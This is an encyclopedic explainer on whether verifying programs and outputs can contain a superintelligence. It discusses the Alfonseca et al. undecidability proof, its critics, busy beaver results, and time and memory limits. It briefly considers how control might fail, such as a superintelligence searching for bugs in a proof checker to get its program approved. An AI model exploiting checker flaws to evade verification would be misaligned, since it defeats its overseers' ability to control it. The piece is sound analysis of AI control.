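# Whether checking programs and outputs can contain a superintelligent machine

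## What does it mean to contain a machine by verification?

Containment by verification is a proposal for controlling a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The machine would be allowed to run a program or release an answer only after a check confirmed that the program or answer followed a stated rule. Engineers already check some safety-critical software this way, including programs that schedule trains. Researchers disagree about whether the method could work for a machine far more capable than the people checking it.

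One widely reported argument against the proposal comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer can answer at all. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. The paper also considers admitting only programs and inputs simple enough to check, but concludes that such restricted classes "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence".

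### The claim and its premises

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement in every case the proof covers. Computer scientists call the requirement a specification. The case that Alfonseca and colleagues make against it takes up one paragraph and rests on five premises:

- Formal verification works only on highly restricted classes of programs and inputs.
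- Programmers would write a superintelligent machine in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation that any computer program can carry out.
- The machine would have powerful sensors.
- It would take the state of the world as its input.
- Society's hardest problems, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, call for a machine with the language, the sensors and the input just described.

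The argument depends heavily on the premise about social problems, because without it a builder could leave out the sensors or the general-purpose language. The paper states only that these features seem unavoidable.

The informal notion of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but the proof uses a technical one. There, a superintelligent machine is a programmable machine that runs a program R. It receives an input D from the external world, computes the output R(D), and acts on the world as a function of that output. R must also be able to imitate a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. The definition requires generality but not cleverness, and an ordinary laptop already has that generality, apart from its finite memory.

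Under the paper's definition, such a machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. A machine locked in a vault with the power off harms nobody, but its owners have not contained it in this sense, because they have also blocked all its harmless actions.

Bostrom sorts methods of control into those that limit what a machine can do and those that shape what it wants. Checking programs and outputs limits what the machine can do. A verifier can impose the limit in three places:

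- **The program, R.** The verifier accepts only members of a restricted program class, a set of programs limited in form so that a checker can establish a chosen property for each of them. One such class contains only programs whose every loop runs a fixed number of times.
- **The input, D.** The program reads only data of a known kind, such as timetables in a set format, and never a live feed from the world.
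- **The output, R(D).** The verifier inspects each answer or command before it takes effect. A runtime monitor does something similar while the program is running: it watches the program and blocks a forbidden action when the program attempts it.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restrictions in a sentence that mentions programs and inputs but not outputs. Earlier in the paper, however, they cite a suggestion by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that a confined machine should answer only yes or no.

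### What a checker can guarantee

Verification differs from testing. A tester runs the program on some inputs and looks at the results, but nobody can try every input because, according to the lecture slides *Program Analysis*, real code has too many paths and far too many states. For example, a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need roughly 10^22 years to try them all.

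A verifier proves that a program meets its specification instead of testing it on examples. Suppose a program doubles any whole number it receives, and the specification requires an even result. Testing a million numbers would leave the next one uncertain, but a verifier can prove the result for every number because twice any whole number is even. The proof guarantees only what the specification states, so it doesn't show that the program leaves the user's files alone. A specification such as "no human comes to harm" concerns events outside the program, so the verifier would also need a world model, a mathematical description of the machine's surroundings that predicts the effects of its actions.

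A checker can wrongly approve a program that breaks the rule or wrongly reject one that keeps it. A sound checker never makes the first error and a complete checker never makes the second, but each may still make the other. Either property is trivial to achieve alone. As the notes *Motivations for static analysis* point out, a checker that rejects every program is sound, and one that never rejects anything is complete. *Of compiler warnings discussions* (2013), a blog post from the makers of Frama-C, a tool for analysing programs in the language C, gives a practical version of the first case. An analyser can catch every access to memory outside the permitted area by printing a warning wherever the program follows a pointer (looks up a memory address), but no programmer would use it.

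Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as requiring both soundness, which blocks harmful actions, and completeness, which allows harmless ones. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe might give up completeness, but would then want to know how many useful programs the checker refuses. A proof that no checker has both properties does not provide that number.

A verifier can refuse fewer programs by demanding a certificate, which is a finite piece of evidence, such as a proof, that a machine can check to confirm that a program meets a rule. Checking a fully written-out proof is mechanical even if finding it takes great ingenuity, so the verifier can leave finding the proof to whoever or whatever wrote the program.

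### Turing machines and decidable questions

The impossibility argument concerns Turing machines, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936 as a mathematical model of computation. A Turing machine has an endless tape and a finite set of internal states. At each step it reads the symbol in front of it, then follows fixed rules to write a symbol, change its state, and move one place left or right or stay where it is. Lecture slides from the University of Washington include a four-line program: go right; return to the first line if the symbol is 0; return to the first line if the symbol is 1; otherwise stop. This machine stops at the first blank to its right, or runs forever if there are only 0s and 1s in that direction.

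A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other Turing machine and an input from its tape, then produces the result the other machine would have produced. The same slides describe it as the basis of the modern stored-program computer, which keeps its programs in memory as data. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, the assumption that a Turing machine can compute anything that any procedure can. If the thesis holds, a limit on what Turing machines can compute applies to every computer, including one that does the checking.

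A yes-or-no question about a set of inputs is decidable if some procedure always stops with the right answer, whichever input it receives. For example, "Is this number even?" is decidable. When a question is undecidable, every procedure fails on at least one input, by answering wrongly or by never answering, though many individual inputs may still be easy. Alfonseca and colleagues say the result on halting means that nobody can predict the behaviour of every program, but that people can still predict the behaviour of many.

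The halting problem is the question whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Running the program settles the matter only if it does stop. If it is still going after a year, it might stop tomorrow. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the standard proof that no procedure answers the question for all programs:

1. Suppose there is a checker that always says correctly whether a given program halts on a given input.
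2. Build a new program, q, with the checker as one of its parts. When q receives the text of a program p, it asks the checker whether p would halt if p received its own text as input.
3. If the checker answers yes, q enters an endless loop. If the checker answers no, q stops at once.
4. Now give q its own text. By its construction, q halts on q if and only if q does not halt on q.
5. This is a contradiction, so the checker in step 1 cannot exist.

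The argument takes any supposedly perfect checker and makes it part of a program that the checker cannot judge correctly. It does not show how common such programs are. Programs like q are contrived, but some natural programs are hard to check too. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for ever larger twin primes (pairs of prime numbers that differ by two) and prints one more digit each time it finds a pair. Mathematicians do not know whether it will go on printing forever. Hamkins and Nenu also note that a program stuck in a repeating loop is comparatively easy to catch, since an observer can recognise the repetition. The hard cases are programs that go on computing without repeating themselves or stopping.

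Alfonseca and colleagues credit the halting result to Turing's 1936 paper, as many textbooks do, but Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not appear in it. Stephen Kleene published a self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in his 1958 book. In *An impossible program* (1965), the computer scientist Christopher Strachey still described the result as folklore among programmers and recalled that Turing had once given him a proof in a railway carriage. Hamkins and Nenu nevertheless think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved the almost identical result that no procedure decides, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol.

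Turing's version, the printing problem, arguably fits containment better. If we replace the symbol with a forbidden command, the problem becomes whether a program will ever issue that command. The proof by contradiction also works here, using a program q that prints the symbol exactly when the checker predicts that it will not.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that extended the undecidability of the halting problem to program behaviour in general. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

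No checker can recognise every program that squares its input. Suppose one could. To find out whether a program a halts on an input i, write a new program t that first runs a on i and then returns the square of t's own input. t squares its input if a halts on i, and otherwise never returns anything. Checking t would therefore determine whether a halts on i, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible. The same construction works with many other tasks in place of squaring, and Alfonseca and colleagues use a version in which the second step harms people.

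Their wording of Rice's theorem is too broad. They write that "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and some do not. But anyone can decide whether a Turing machine has fewer than a hundred states by counting them, or whether a program contains a loop instruction by reading its text. The theorem applies only to properties determined by the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, so that any two programs that compute the same thing either both have the property or both lack it.

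A rule such as "every loop must run a fixed number of times" restricts the text of a program, so a checker can enforce it on any program. In a simple language with no other way of repeating a step, the rule also guarantees that every program obeying it stops. The checker is incomplete, however, because it will refuse many programs that would have stopped anyway. Rice's theorem allows such a checker because it rules out only those that cover all programs, always answer, and are both sound and complete for a property of what the programs compute.

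The paper gives "harm humans" as an example of a property that falls under the theorem. It falls under the theorem only once someone has specified how outputs affect the world, because the same string of digits may be harmless on a screen and lethal when it controls a valve.

### The paper's history and reception

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues) first appeared as a preprint in 2016, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published an expanded version in January 2021. The later version softens some claims. The 2016 abstract argues that "such containment" is impossible in principle, while the 2021 abstract says "total containment". The 2021 version also adds that many individual programs remain predictable, and it discusses approximate methods that would leave a small but positive error rate. The sentence on restricted classes of programs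 and inputs is identical in both versions.

Press coverage mostly dropped the qualifications. Motherboard's *Containing a Superintelligent AI Is Theoretically Impossible* (2016) covered the preprint, though its reporter added that failing to predict an algorithm does not prevent anyone from making it behave properly in the first place. The Max Planck Society's press release for the journal version, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, said that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". ScienceAlert asked whether people could control such a machine and answered "Almost definitely not." TNW's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) stayed closer to the theorem by describing what algorithms could not do.

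In the press release, co-author Iyad Rahwan said that people waiting for a containment algorithm might not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped to contain the machine. He concluded that this made the algorithm unusable, which seems too strong. The operators could set a time limit and refuse any program the checker had not decided on within, say, an hour. If the checker's approvals are always correct, the time-limited checker is sound but incomplete. It lets no harmful program through, although it falls short of containment as the paper defines it.

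Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021) quoted an email in which Alfonseca, the lead author, wrote that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all", a more modest claim than the headlines made. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (February 2021), which objected that many popular summaries had treated a theorem about arbitrary programs as a conclusion about the particular programs that engineers choose to build.

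## What does the impossibility proof show?

Alfonseca and colleagues give a short proof that is correct as a theorem about all programs. Applying it to superintelligent machines is more doubtful, because that requires an assumption about what such a machine can do.

### The reduction from halting to harm

The proof involves three programs:

- **Harm(R, D)** returns TRUE if running program R on input D will harm humans, and FALSE if it will not.
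- **Control(R, D)** calls Harm(R, D). It disables the run if the result is TRUE and allows the run if the result is FALSE.
- **HaltHarm(T, I)** takes a Turing machine T and an input I. It runs T on I and, if T stops, goes on to run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and finishes in finite time.

Control is easy to write once Harm exists, so the proof concerns Harm. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm always stops with the right answer, whatever program and input it receives.
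2. Choose any Turing machine T and any input I. Call Harm with HaltHarm as the program and the pair (T, I) as the input.
3. HaltHarm reaches HarmHumans only if T stops on I. Harm therefore returns TRUE if T stops on I, and FALSE if T runs forever.
4. Anyone who had Harm could use it in this way to solve the halting problem. Since no procedure solves the halting problem, Harm cannot exist.

This is Theorem 1 of the paper, which states that the harming problem is undecidable. Step 3 works only if running T is harmless in itself. Otherwise HaltHarm might hurt someone while T was still running, and we couldn't tell from an answer of TRUE whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues deal with this by noting that a Turing machine has no contact with the external world, so in their model computation alone never harms anybody, however general it is.

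As in the squaring example, the second task could be almost anything, so the argument doesn't depend on what "harm" means. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same construction with a program that tries to solve a puzzle and opens a safe if it succeeds. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) traces the core of the argument to Rice's 1953 paper.

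### From all programs to one machine

Theorem 1 is about a checker that has to judge every program, whereas people containing a superintelligence would have to judge only one machine. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two cases with Assumption 2, which has three parts. The program R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. The possible inputs D must include everything that a universal Turing machine can run. The language of R must contain at least one explicit operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people in finite time. From this they derive Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable.

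CSER made two objections in its reply of February 2021. The first is that engineers need to judge particular programs, not every possible program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure settles every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The second objection is that builders could design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines.

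The point about particular programs is true, but the corollary still holds because HaltHarm is itself a particular program, two lines long and easy to read. It takes T and I as input, and no procedure can decide for every input whether HaltHarm will harm someone. Restricting the question to one program does not remove the undecidability if that program's input can be another program.

An engineer could still prove that HaltHarm harms people on some inputs, since any T that stops immediately leads to harm, and then refuse to run it at all. Control rules out this blanket refusal because it requires deciding each input separately and allowing every harmless one. An engineer may be able to settle with a single proof whether a program is safe on every input, but no procedure can correctly decide, for each possible input, whether HaltHarm is safe on it.

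CSER's reply therefore depends on the claim about subroutines, which contradicts Assumption 2. CSER argues that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and that a capable system would mostly run routines that finish and help with its task. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER points out that people still do not execute arbitrary programs and usually act for reasons.

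This seems right in principle. However, CSER does not describe a design with the required property, and it accepts that complex programs may remain very hard to predict in practice. Some existing systems also come close to doing what CSER would have builders avoid. Pérez-Acle notes that language models that use tools write code and submit it for execution.

### Universality alone is not enough

CSER may have conceded more than it needed to. A machine can run arbitrary subroutines and still be safe.

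Consider a program U that reads a Turing machine T and an input I, simulates T on I, and writes the result to a memory that nothing else can read. U can simulate any computation, so it meets the first two parts of Assumption 2, but it cannot affect anything outside itself. If computation alone harms nobody, as the proof of Theorem 1 requires, then Harm(U, (T, I)) is FALSE for every T and I, and a one-line function that always returns FALSE correctly decides Harm for U. We can therefore know that U is harmless even though no procedure can tell on which inputs it will stop.

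A machine's ability to simulate any Turing machine therefore does not imply that it cannot be contained. Rice's theorem is consistent with this, because it does not limit what someone can prove about U.

U is safe because it lacks HarmHumans, but adding HarmHumans to the programming language would not by itself make U dangerous. C, for example, lets programmers delete files, but a C program that never uses that feature deletes nothing. For the undecidability to return, the machine must behave like HaltHarm, carrying out whatever computation it receives and letting the outcome determine whether the harmful operation happens in the real world. Under Assumption 2, R can simulate anything and the harmful operation is available. Corollary 3 also requires the two to be connected in this way, which Assumption 2 does not state.

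One can read the connection into a later sentence of the paper, which describes the superintelligent machine as a superset of the Turing machines. If R accepts any program in its own language, including programs that call HarmHumans, and executes those calls for real, the corollary does hold. R's builders could avoid this result by running untrusted programs in an environment where the programs' calls have no effect.

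They could also block the harmful operation. If harm were one explicit instruction, a runtime monitor could let R run and halt it when it called HarmHumans. Harmless runs would finish, and no run would hurt anyone. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the monitor never has to predict anything. It allows or stops each action as it comes up, whereas Control has to decide before the run begins. Pérez-Acle proves more generally that watching a program is enough to catch every violation of a rule that forbids a specific operation.

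Real machines do not label their harmful actions. A monitor would need a definition of harm and a model of the world to recognise that a particular command to a valve, or message to a laboratory, was going to hurt someone. The HarmHumans operation makes the proof possible, but using it means treating this recognition problem as already solved. The proof is therefore about predicting whether a known harmful instruction will run. Engineers can often avoid having to predict this, but they still have to tell which actions are harmful, which the proof does not address.

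### The cost of allowing every harmless run

The problem is hard only because Control has to be complete as well as sound. Pérez-Acle shows that the difficulty lies in confirming that programs follow a rule. If the rule is "never open the safe", a checker can eventually identify every program that breaks it by simulating the program until it opens the safe, but no checker can confirm every program that keeps the rule, because the next step of the simulation might always open the safe.

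His example is a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or refute since 1742. Simulating the program for a million steps turns up no violation, but nobody can currently certify that it is safe.

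Pérez-Acle also shows that any sound checker with a rulebook n bits long fails to approve some rule-abiding program only about n bits long. The construction resembles the one in the halting proof. The program contains the checker, looks for the checker's approval of the program itself, and breaks the rule if it finds that approval. A sound checker cannot approve this program, so the program never breaks the rule, and the checker has failed to approve a program that obeys it. The extra code is short and does not grow with the checker. A longer rulebook will cover more programs, but it will still miss a program of this kind that is only slightly longer than the rulebook.

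This may not matter much for containment. A superintelligence could write such programs deliberately, but the verifier just wouldn't run them. The operators care about how many of the programs they want to run are blocked. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs alongside self-referential ones and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is mildly encouraging, though random programs are a poor guide to useful ones.

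He suggests a weaker requirement than completeness. The operators would specify which programs a gatekeeper must admit and which it must refuse, and would allow either decision on the rest. The gatekeeper then needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. A suitable restricted class of programs could serve as this list.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede a small but positive error rate in the 2021 version of their paper. The theorem would still hold if every one of these errors were a refusal of something harmless, so it does not imply the alarming result that some harmful programs must get through.

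### The busy beaver example

Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment with a problem about very small Turing machines to show how hard containment would be in practice. When machines with n states and two symbols start on a blank tape, some run forever and others stop. Of those that stop, a busy beaver is one that leaves the most non-blank symbols on the tape. A closely related contest counts steps instead. No procedure finds the winner for every n, because anyone who knew the most steps a halting n-state machine can take would know how long to wait before concluding that an n-state machine will never stop.

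Alfonseca and colleagues report that mathematicians knew the winners only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state machine then known wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others appeared to run forever, and nobody had proved that they did. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that if machines this small resist analysis, a superintelligent machine with an arbitrarily large number of states must be even harder to analyze.

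Mathematicians have since settled the five-state case. In spring 2024, a contributor to the online collaboration bbchallenge, known as mxdys, released a complete proof written in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. It shows that the machine Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989 takes the most steps before halting, 47,176,870. In 1990, Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

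There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state machines. Many of them differ only in the names of their states or in instructions that they never reach, and leaving out these duplicates reduced the number to 181,385,789. The collaboration then applied a series of programs that it calls deciders. A decider always stops, and answers that a machine halts, that it never halts, or that the decider cannot tell. Whatever one method left unresolved went on to another:

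| Method | Proved never to halt | Proved to halt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detecting loops, including patterns that repeat further along the tape | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Closed sets based on short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Three further closed-set methods | 6,617 | 0 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Converting to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
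| **Total** | **133,005,895** | **48,379,894** |

The closed-set methods prove, without simulating every step, that a machine runs forever. A configuration is a complete description of the machine at one moment, including its state, its position on the tape and the tape's contents. The decider looks for a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and is closed, meaning that one step from any member leads to another member. If such a set exists, the machine never halts.

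The closed-set proofs show that predicting what a program will do does not always require simulating it, although Alfonseca and colleagues write that any solution to the harming problem "must simulate the execution of R(D)". The collaboration also proved that a machine known as Skelet #1 never halts, even though it enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, which is further than any computer could run it.

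Suppose the operators give HaltHarm each of the 181 million machines with a blank tape. It would harm people in the 48,379,894 cases where the machine halts, and do no harm in the other 133,005,895. A sound checker that used only loop detection and the first closed-set method would approve all but 6,654 (about 0.005%) of the harmless runs. So a checker for an undecidable problem can be nearly complete on a particular collection of cases. We can't infer anything about useful software from this percentage, though, since most five-state machines do very little.

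### Single cases and general methods

The five-state result does not contradict the undecidability theorem. Any finite list of machines has a table of correct answers, and a program that looks up answers in that table decides the question for the whole list. The halting problem for five-state machines on a blank tape was therefore always decidable, but nobody had proved which table was right. The 40 or so machines in the paper were difficult open problems, not instances of undecidability. Alfonseca and colleagues partly acknowledge this in the 2021 version, where they say that the problem can be decided for a given n, but that the algorithm's complexity must grow without limit as n increases.

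The result also gives little reason to hope for a general method. The deciders failed on 13 machines that needed individual proofs, and the formal proof for one of them is almost 7,000 lines long. With six states, there are about 33 billion machines. Blanchard and colleagues report that about 1,214 remain unsolved, despite new deciders and some 2,000 individual proofs. The paper's record for a six-state machine, more than 10^36534 steps, is out of date. The current record is larger than a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

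One of the unsolved six-state machines, Antihydra, in effect computes a sequence that begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. An even number x is followed by 3x/2, and an odd number x by (3x − 1)/2. The machine halts if odd numbers ever come up more than twice as often as even ones. The chance of this is less than one in 10^224,000,000 according to a probabilistic argument, but nobody has proved whether the machine halts, and the problem resembles the notoriously difficult Collatz conjecture. If we connected HarmHumans to Antihydra's halting instruction, a sound checker would have to refuse the program today even though it is almost certainly harmless.

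The limit is more fundamental for some larger machines. Programmers have built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it cannot prove that the machine runs forever. A verifier that accepts only proofs from ZF could then never approve a program that does harm only if this machine halts.

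However, the comparison with superintelligence is weak in two ways. The busy beaver problem requires mathematicians to determine whether each machine with a given number of states halts, including machines nobody designed or wants, whereas a verifier can reject any program that is too hard to analyse. The number of states is also a poor measure of difficulty. A machine with a million states that moves one place to the right in each of them and then stops is easy to analyse, while Antihydra, which has only six, is hard to analyse.

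### The broader case for pessimism

Some researchers think containment is impossible for reasons that go beyond the HaltHarm proof. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) points out that a proof is only as trustworthy as whatever checked it. The checker might contain a mistake, so someone must check the checker, then check that check, and so on. The chain usually ends with a human, whom nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that verification can make us more and more confident but never certain. He cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and estimates of 2.3 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of software.

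The history of busy beavers supports his concern. When Brady published the four-state value in 1983, he had examined the last remaining machines in long printouts and satisfied himself that none would stop. Georgi Georgiev's 2003 program, which produced the list of 40 or so machines, was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. The Coq proof leaves far less to take on trust, though it doesn't end the regress. A reader who trusts Coq has to check only one file of 121 lines, which states the theorem and its definitions. Yampolskiy himself writes that probabilistic verification should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

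His regress applies to every program, including those that schedule trains, so it cannot by itself explain why a superintelligence would be harder to contain. A stronger worry is that a superintelligence that wanted its program approved could search for a bug in the checker. Coq experts who reviewed the busy beaver proof also made sure that it did not exploit a bug in Coq to establish a false result. An obscure bug will probably never matter when the prover is an honest mathematician, so past experience with human provers may overstate how far a checker can be trusted with a superintelligence's proofs.

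Yampolskiy also proposes that the more capable a system is, the less likely it is to be predictable, controllable or verifiable. He argues this by analogy with pairs such as position and momentum in quantum mechanics, and does not derive it. An unpredictable system can still be verifiable in some respects. Nobody can predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than any human, but a small separate program can easily check that each move is legal before it is played.

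In a later paper, *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) puts the burden of proof on those who think the control problem is solvable, arguing that nobody has shown that it is, even in principle. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and concludes that the best achievable result is "Safer AI", not completely safe AI. He accepts that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, but he thinks that progress will eventually force everyone to face the hardest case, and that partial safety is not good enough when human survival is at stake.

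Much depends on whether builders can choose to stay with easier cases. Computability theory doesn't bear on that question, which is about competition and restraint. The claim about partial safety seems too strong. A method that reduced the chance of a catastrophe from one in ten to one in a thousand would be very valuable, even if no method could reduce it to zero.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* lists five obstacles: incompleteness, indeterminacy, incorrigibility, unverifiability and incomputability. The incomputability argument comes from Alfonseca and colleagues. Two of the others concern a machine's values: programmers have no agreed moral code to write down, and a machine pursuing a goal may resist correction. These are serious problems for giving a machine good aims, but they bear less directly on a verifier that limits what the machine can do. The incompleteness argument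 shows that no machine can consistently follow certain orders, such as "Disobey this order", but it doesn't follow that the machine will do harm.

Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI does and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. Proving that complete control is impossible is easier than proving that containment is impossible, because containment does not require predicting everything the AI does.

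The unverifiability argument uses Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that can express arithmetic. Suppose such a system can prove the statement "if A is provable in this system, then A is true". By the theorem, it can then prove A. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable, because it could then prove every statement. Haider takes A to be "this AI is safe" and concludes that a machine cannot reliably prove its own safety or that of a more powerful successor.

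Löb's theorem is an obstacle to blanket trust. A machine that reasons in some formal system cannot prove, within that system, that whatever its successor proves in the same system will be true. But it can still prove particular facts about the successor by examining its code, for example that the code never issues a certain command. It does not have to establish first that its own reasoning is sound. The theorem also does not prevent an outside verifier from proving such facts. Haider ends by recommending risk management, with formal verification as one of the imperfect tools.

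The most ambitious recent version of the pessimistic argument concerns machines that rewrite themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) represents self-modification as a computable operation that turns one program into the next. He applies Rice's theorem to the property of remaining safe, and proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a program certified as safe will produce another safe one. He argues that a supervising AI would not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would itself be a general intelligence and would need its own supervisor. He accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, but concludes that a guarantee can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes, and he does not count such a system as general.

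The word "only" seems too strong. Suppose a machine can rewrite all of its code except a final filter, which replaces any forbidden output with a blank. Its computations may change endlessly, but no version will produce a forbidden output. A supervisor also doesn't always need to be as intelligent as the system it supervises. Coq could check the busy beaver proof without being able to discover it, and a verifier could similarly reject any modification that lacks a new certificate.

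Gumbau Mezquita discusses measures of this kind, including proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety. In his view, they sacrifice some of the system's freedom to change, the speed of verification or the exactness of the guarantee. His disagreement with CSER is therefore partly about how much these measures sacrifice, which his theorem does not measure.

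## Does limiting time and memory make checking possible?

The undecidability proofs concern machines with unlimited memory and time. Real computers have a fixed amount of memory, and their operators can switch them off. A computer with finite memory can be in only finitely many states, so every yes-or-no question about its behaviour is decidable in principle, but finding the answer can take too long to be practical.

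### Checking every input

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest exact method. It assumes that someone has written a function that takes an input and the machine's output and returns true if the output is acceptable. If the machine always halts and its inputs are always L bits long, a verifier can run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the function to each input and its output. This always ends with the right answer, but the paper describes the problem as "decidable, though intractable".

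The table assumes a verifier that checks a billion inputs per second:

| Input length L | Example | Number of inputs | Time needed |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 20 bits | Twenty on/off switches | 1,048,576 | A thousandth of a second |
| 32 bits | Four characters of text | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 64 bits | Eight characters of text | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 16,000 bits | A page of 2,000 characters | 3 × 10^4,816 | 10^4,800 years |

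Melo and colleagues suggest that engineers should keep the number of possibilities near 2^80, far below the 2^1,000,000 states of a one-megabit memory. Hardware that performed 10^18 checks per second could check 2^80 cases in two weeks. But 80 bits hold only ten characters of text, so exhaustive checking suits small components much better than a machine that reads documents. Melo and colleagues prefer to filter the outputs as the machine runs.

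These figures apply to one crude method. A proof can cover every input at once, as the earlier one about doubling does, so the full 2^L applies only when the verifier has no useful information about how the program works.

The limit on input length is essential. Melo and colleagues also make the broader claim that making halting decidable makes a system's other properties decidable, but Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample for inputs of unlimited length. For any Turing machine M, we can write a program that reads a number n, simulates M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program stops on every input. But its output is always 0 if and only if M never halts, and no procedure can decide that for every M.

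### The price of a time limit

Operators can also limit how long a program runs. Many systems already do this with timeouts, and the Ethereum blockchain gives each transaction a budget of computation called gas. With a limit of T steps, a checker only needs to determine whether the program will open the safe within T steps, not whether it will ever open it. The checker can find out by running the program in isolation for T steps.

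Pérez-Acle, in his single-author preprint, asks whether a checker could reach the answer sooner by studying the program's text. He proves that no checker can do so for every program if it must always be right:

1. Take any checker that always says correctly whether a given program opens the safe within T steps.
2. Write a program d that contains a copy of the checker and can reproduce its own text. d begins by running the checker on d itself, with the limit T.
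3. If the checker's verdict is "permitted", d opens the safe. If the verdict is "forbidden", d stops without opening it.
4. Suppose the verdict arrives with a few steps to spare before the limit. Then it is wrong, because d does the opposite.
5. The checker is always right, so its verdict on d cannot arrive in time. It must spend roughly T steps on d.

"Roughly" allows for the overhead of running one program inside another. If this slows the checker by a constant factor k, then its running time t on d satisfies t ≥ (T − c)/k − ℓ, where c is a small constant for the steps d takes after the verdict and ℓ is the length of the checker's input, which grows only with the logarithm of T. Writing down a limit of a trillion steps takes about 40 bits, so a short program d can make the checker run for about a trillion steps.

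Pérez-Acle built this program for eight checkers and tried eight time limits, from 8 steps to 1,024. One checker simulated the program for the whole limit. It was right all eight times, at a cost of T + 1 steps, and also right on 40 ordinary test cases. The other seven were wrong every time:

- Two simulated the program for only part of the limit, T/2 steps or √T steps.
- One searched the program's text for the forbidden operation.
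- One judged programs by their length.
- Two gave the same verdict on everything, always permitting or always forbidding.
- One flipped a coin.

The coin failed every time in Pérez-Acle's experiments, though guessing should succeed about half the time. The experiments use fixed random seeds, so the program could presumably reproduce the flip. The construction requires a working copy of the checker, including any random numbers the checker uses.

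The full-length checker is right to permit d, but only because d receives the verdict after the time limit T, too late to open the safe within it. If nobody stopped the machine at T, d would open the safe a few steps later, so this kind of approval is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces the limit.

Despite the theorem, checking a program on one known input is usually practical. Operators who can run a program for an hour can usually run it in isolation for an hour first, which roughly doubles the computing time. Pérez-Acle notes that in the worst case, no always-correct check can be faster than such a trial run by more than a constant factor. Checking becomes impractical when one approval has to cover every input, because the verifier may then need 2^L trial runs of T steps each. A trial run also has to use the same input as the real one, which is difficult when the input is live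 data.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that may refuse programs. Such a checker can give up on d immediately and still approve other programs quickly, especially if they come with certificates. Pérez-Acle leaves open whether every verdict under a time limit could have a short certificate that is quick to check. A positive answer would settle a major open question in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, because every problem solvable in exponential time would then have answers that are quick to verify.

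### The price of limited memory

If the program has no deadline, an exact checker can still rely on the computer's finite memory. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it receives no new input, each state determines the next one, so a computer that returns to an earlier state repeats the same loop forever. Because it must return to an earlier state within 2^m steps, a program that hasn't opened the safe by then never will.

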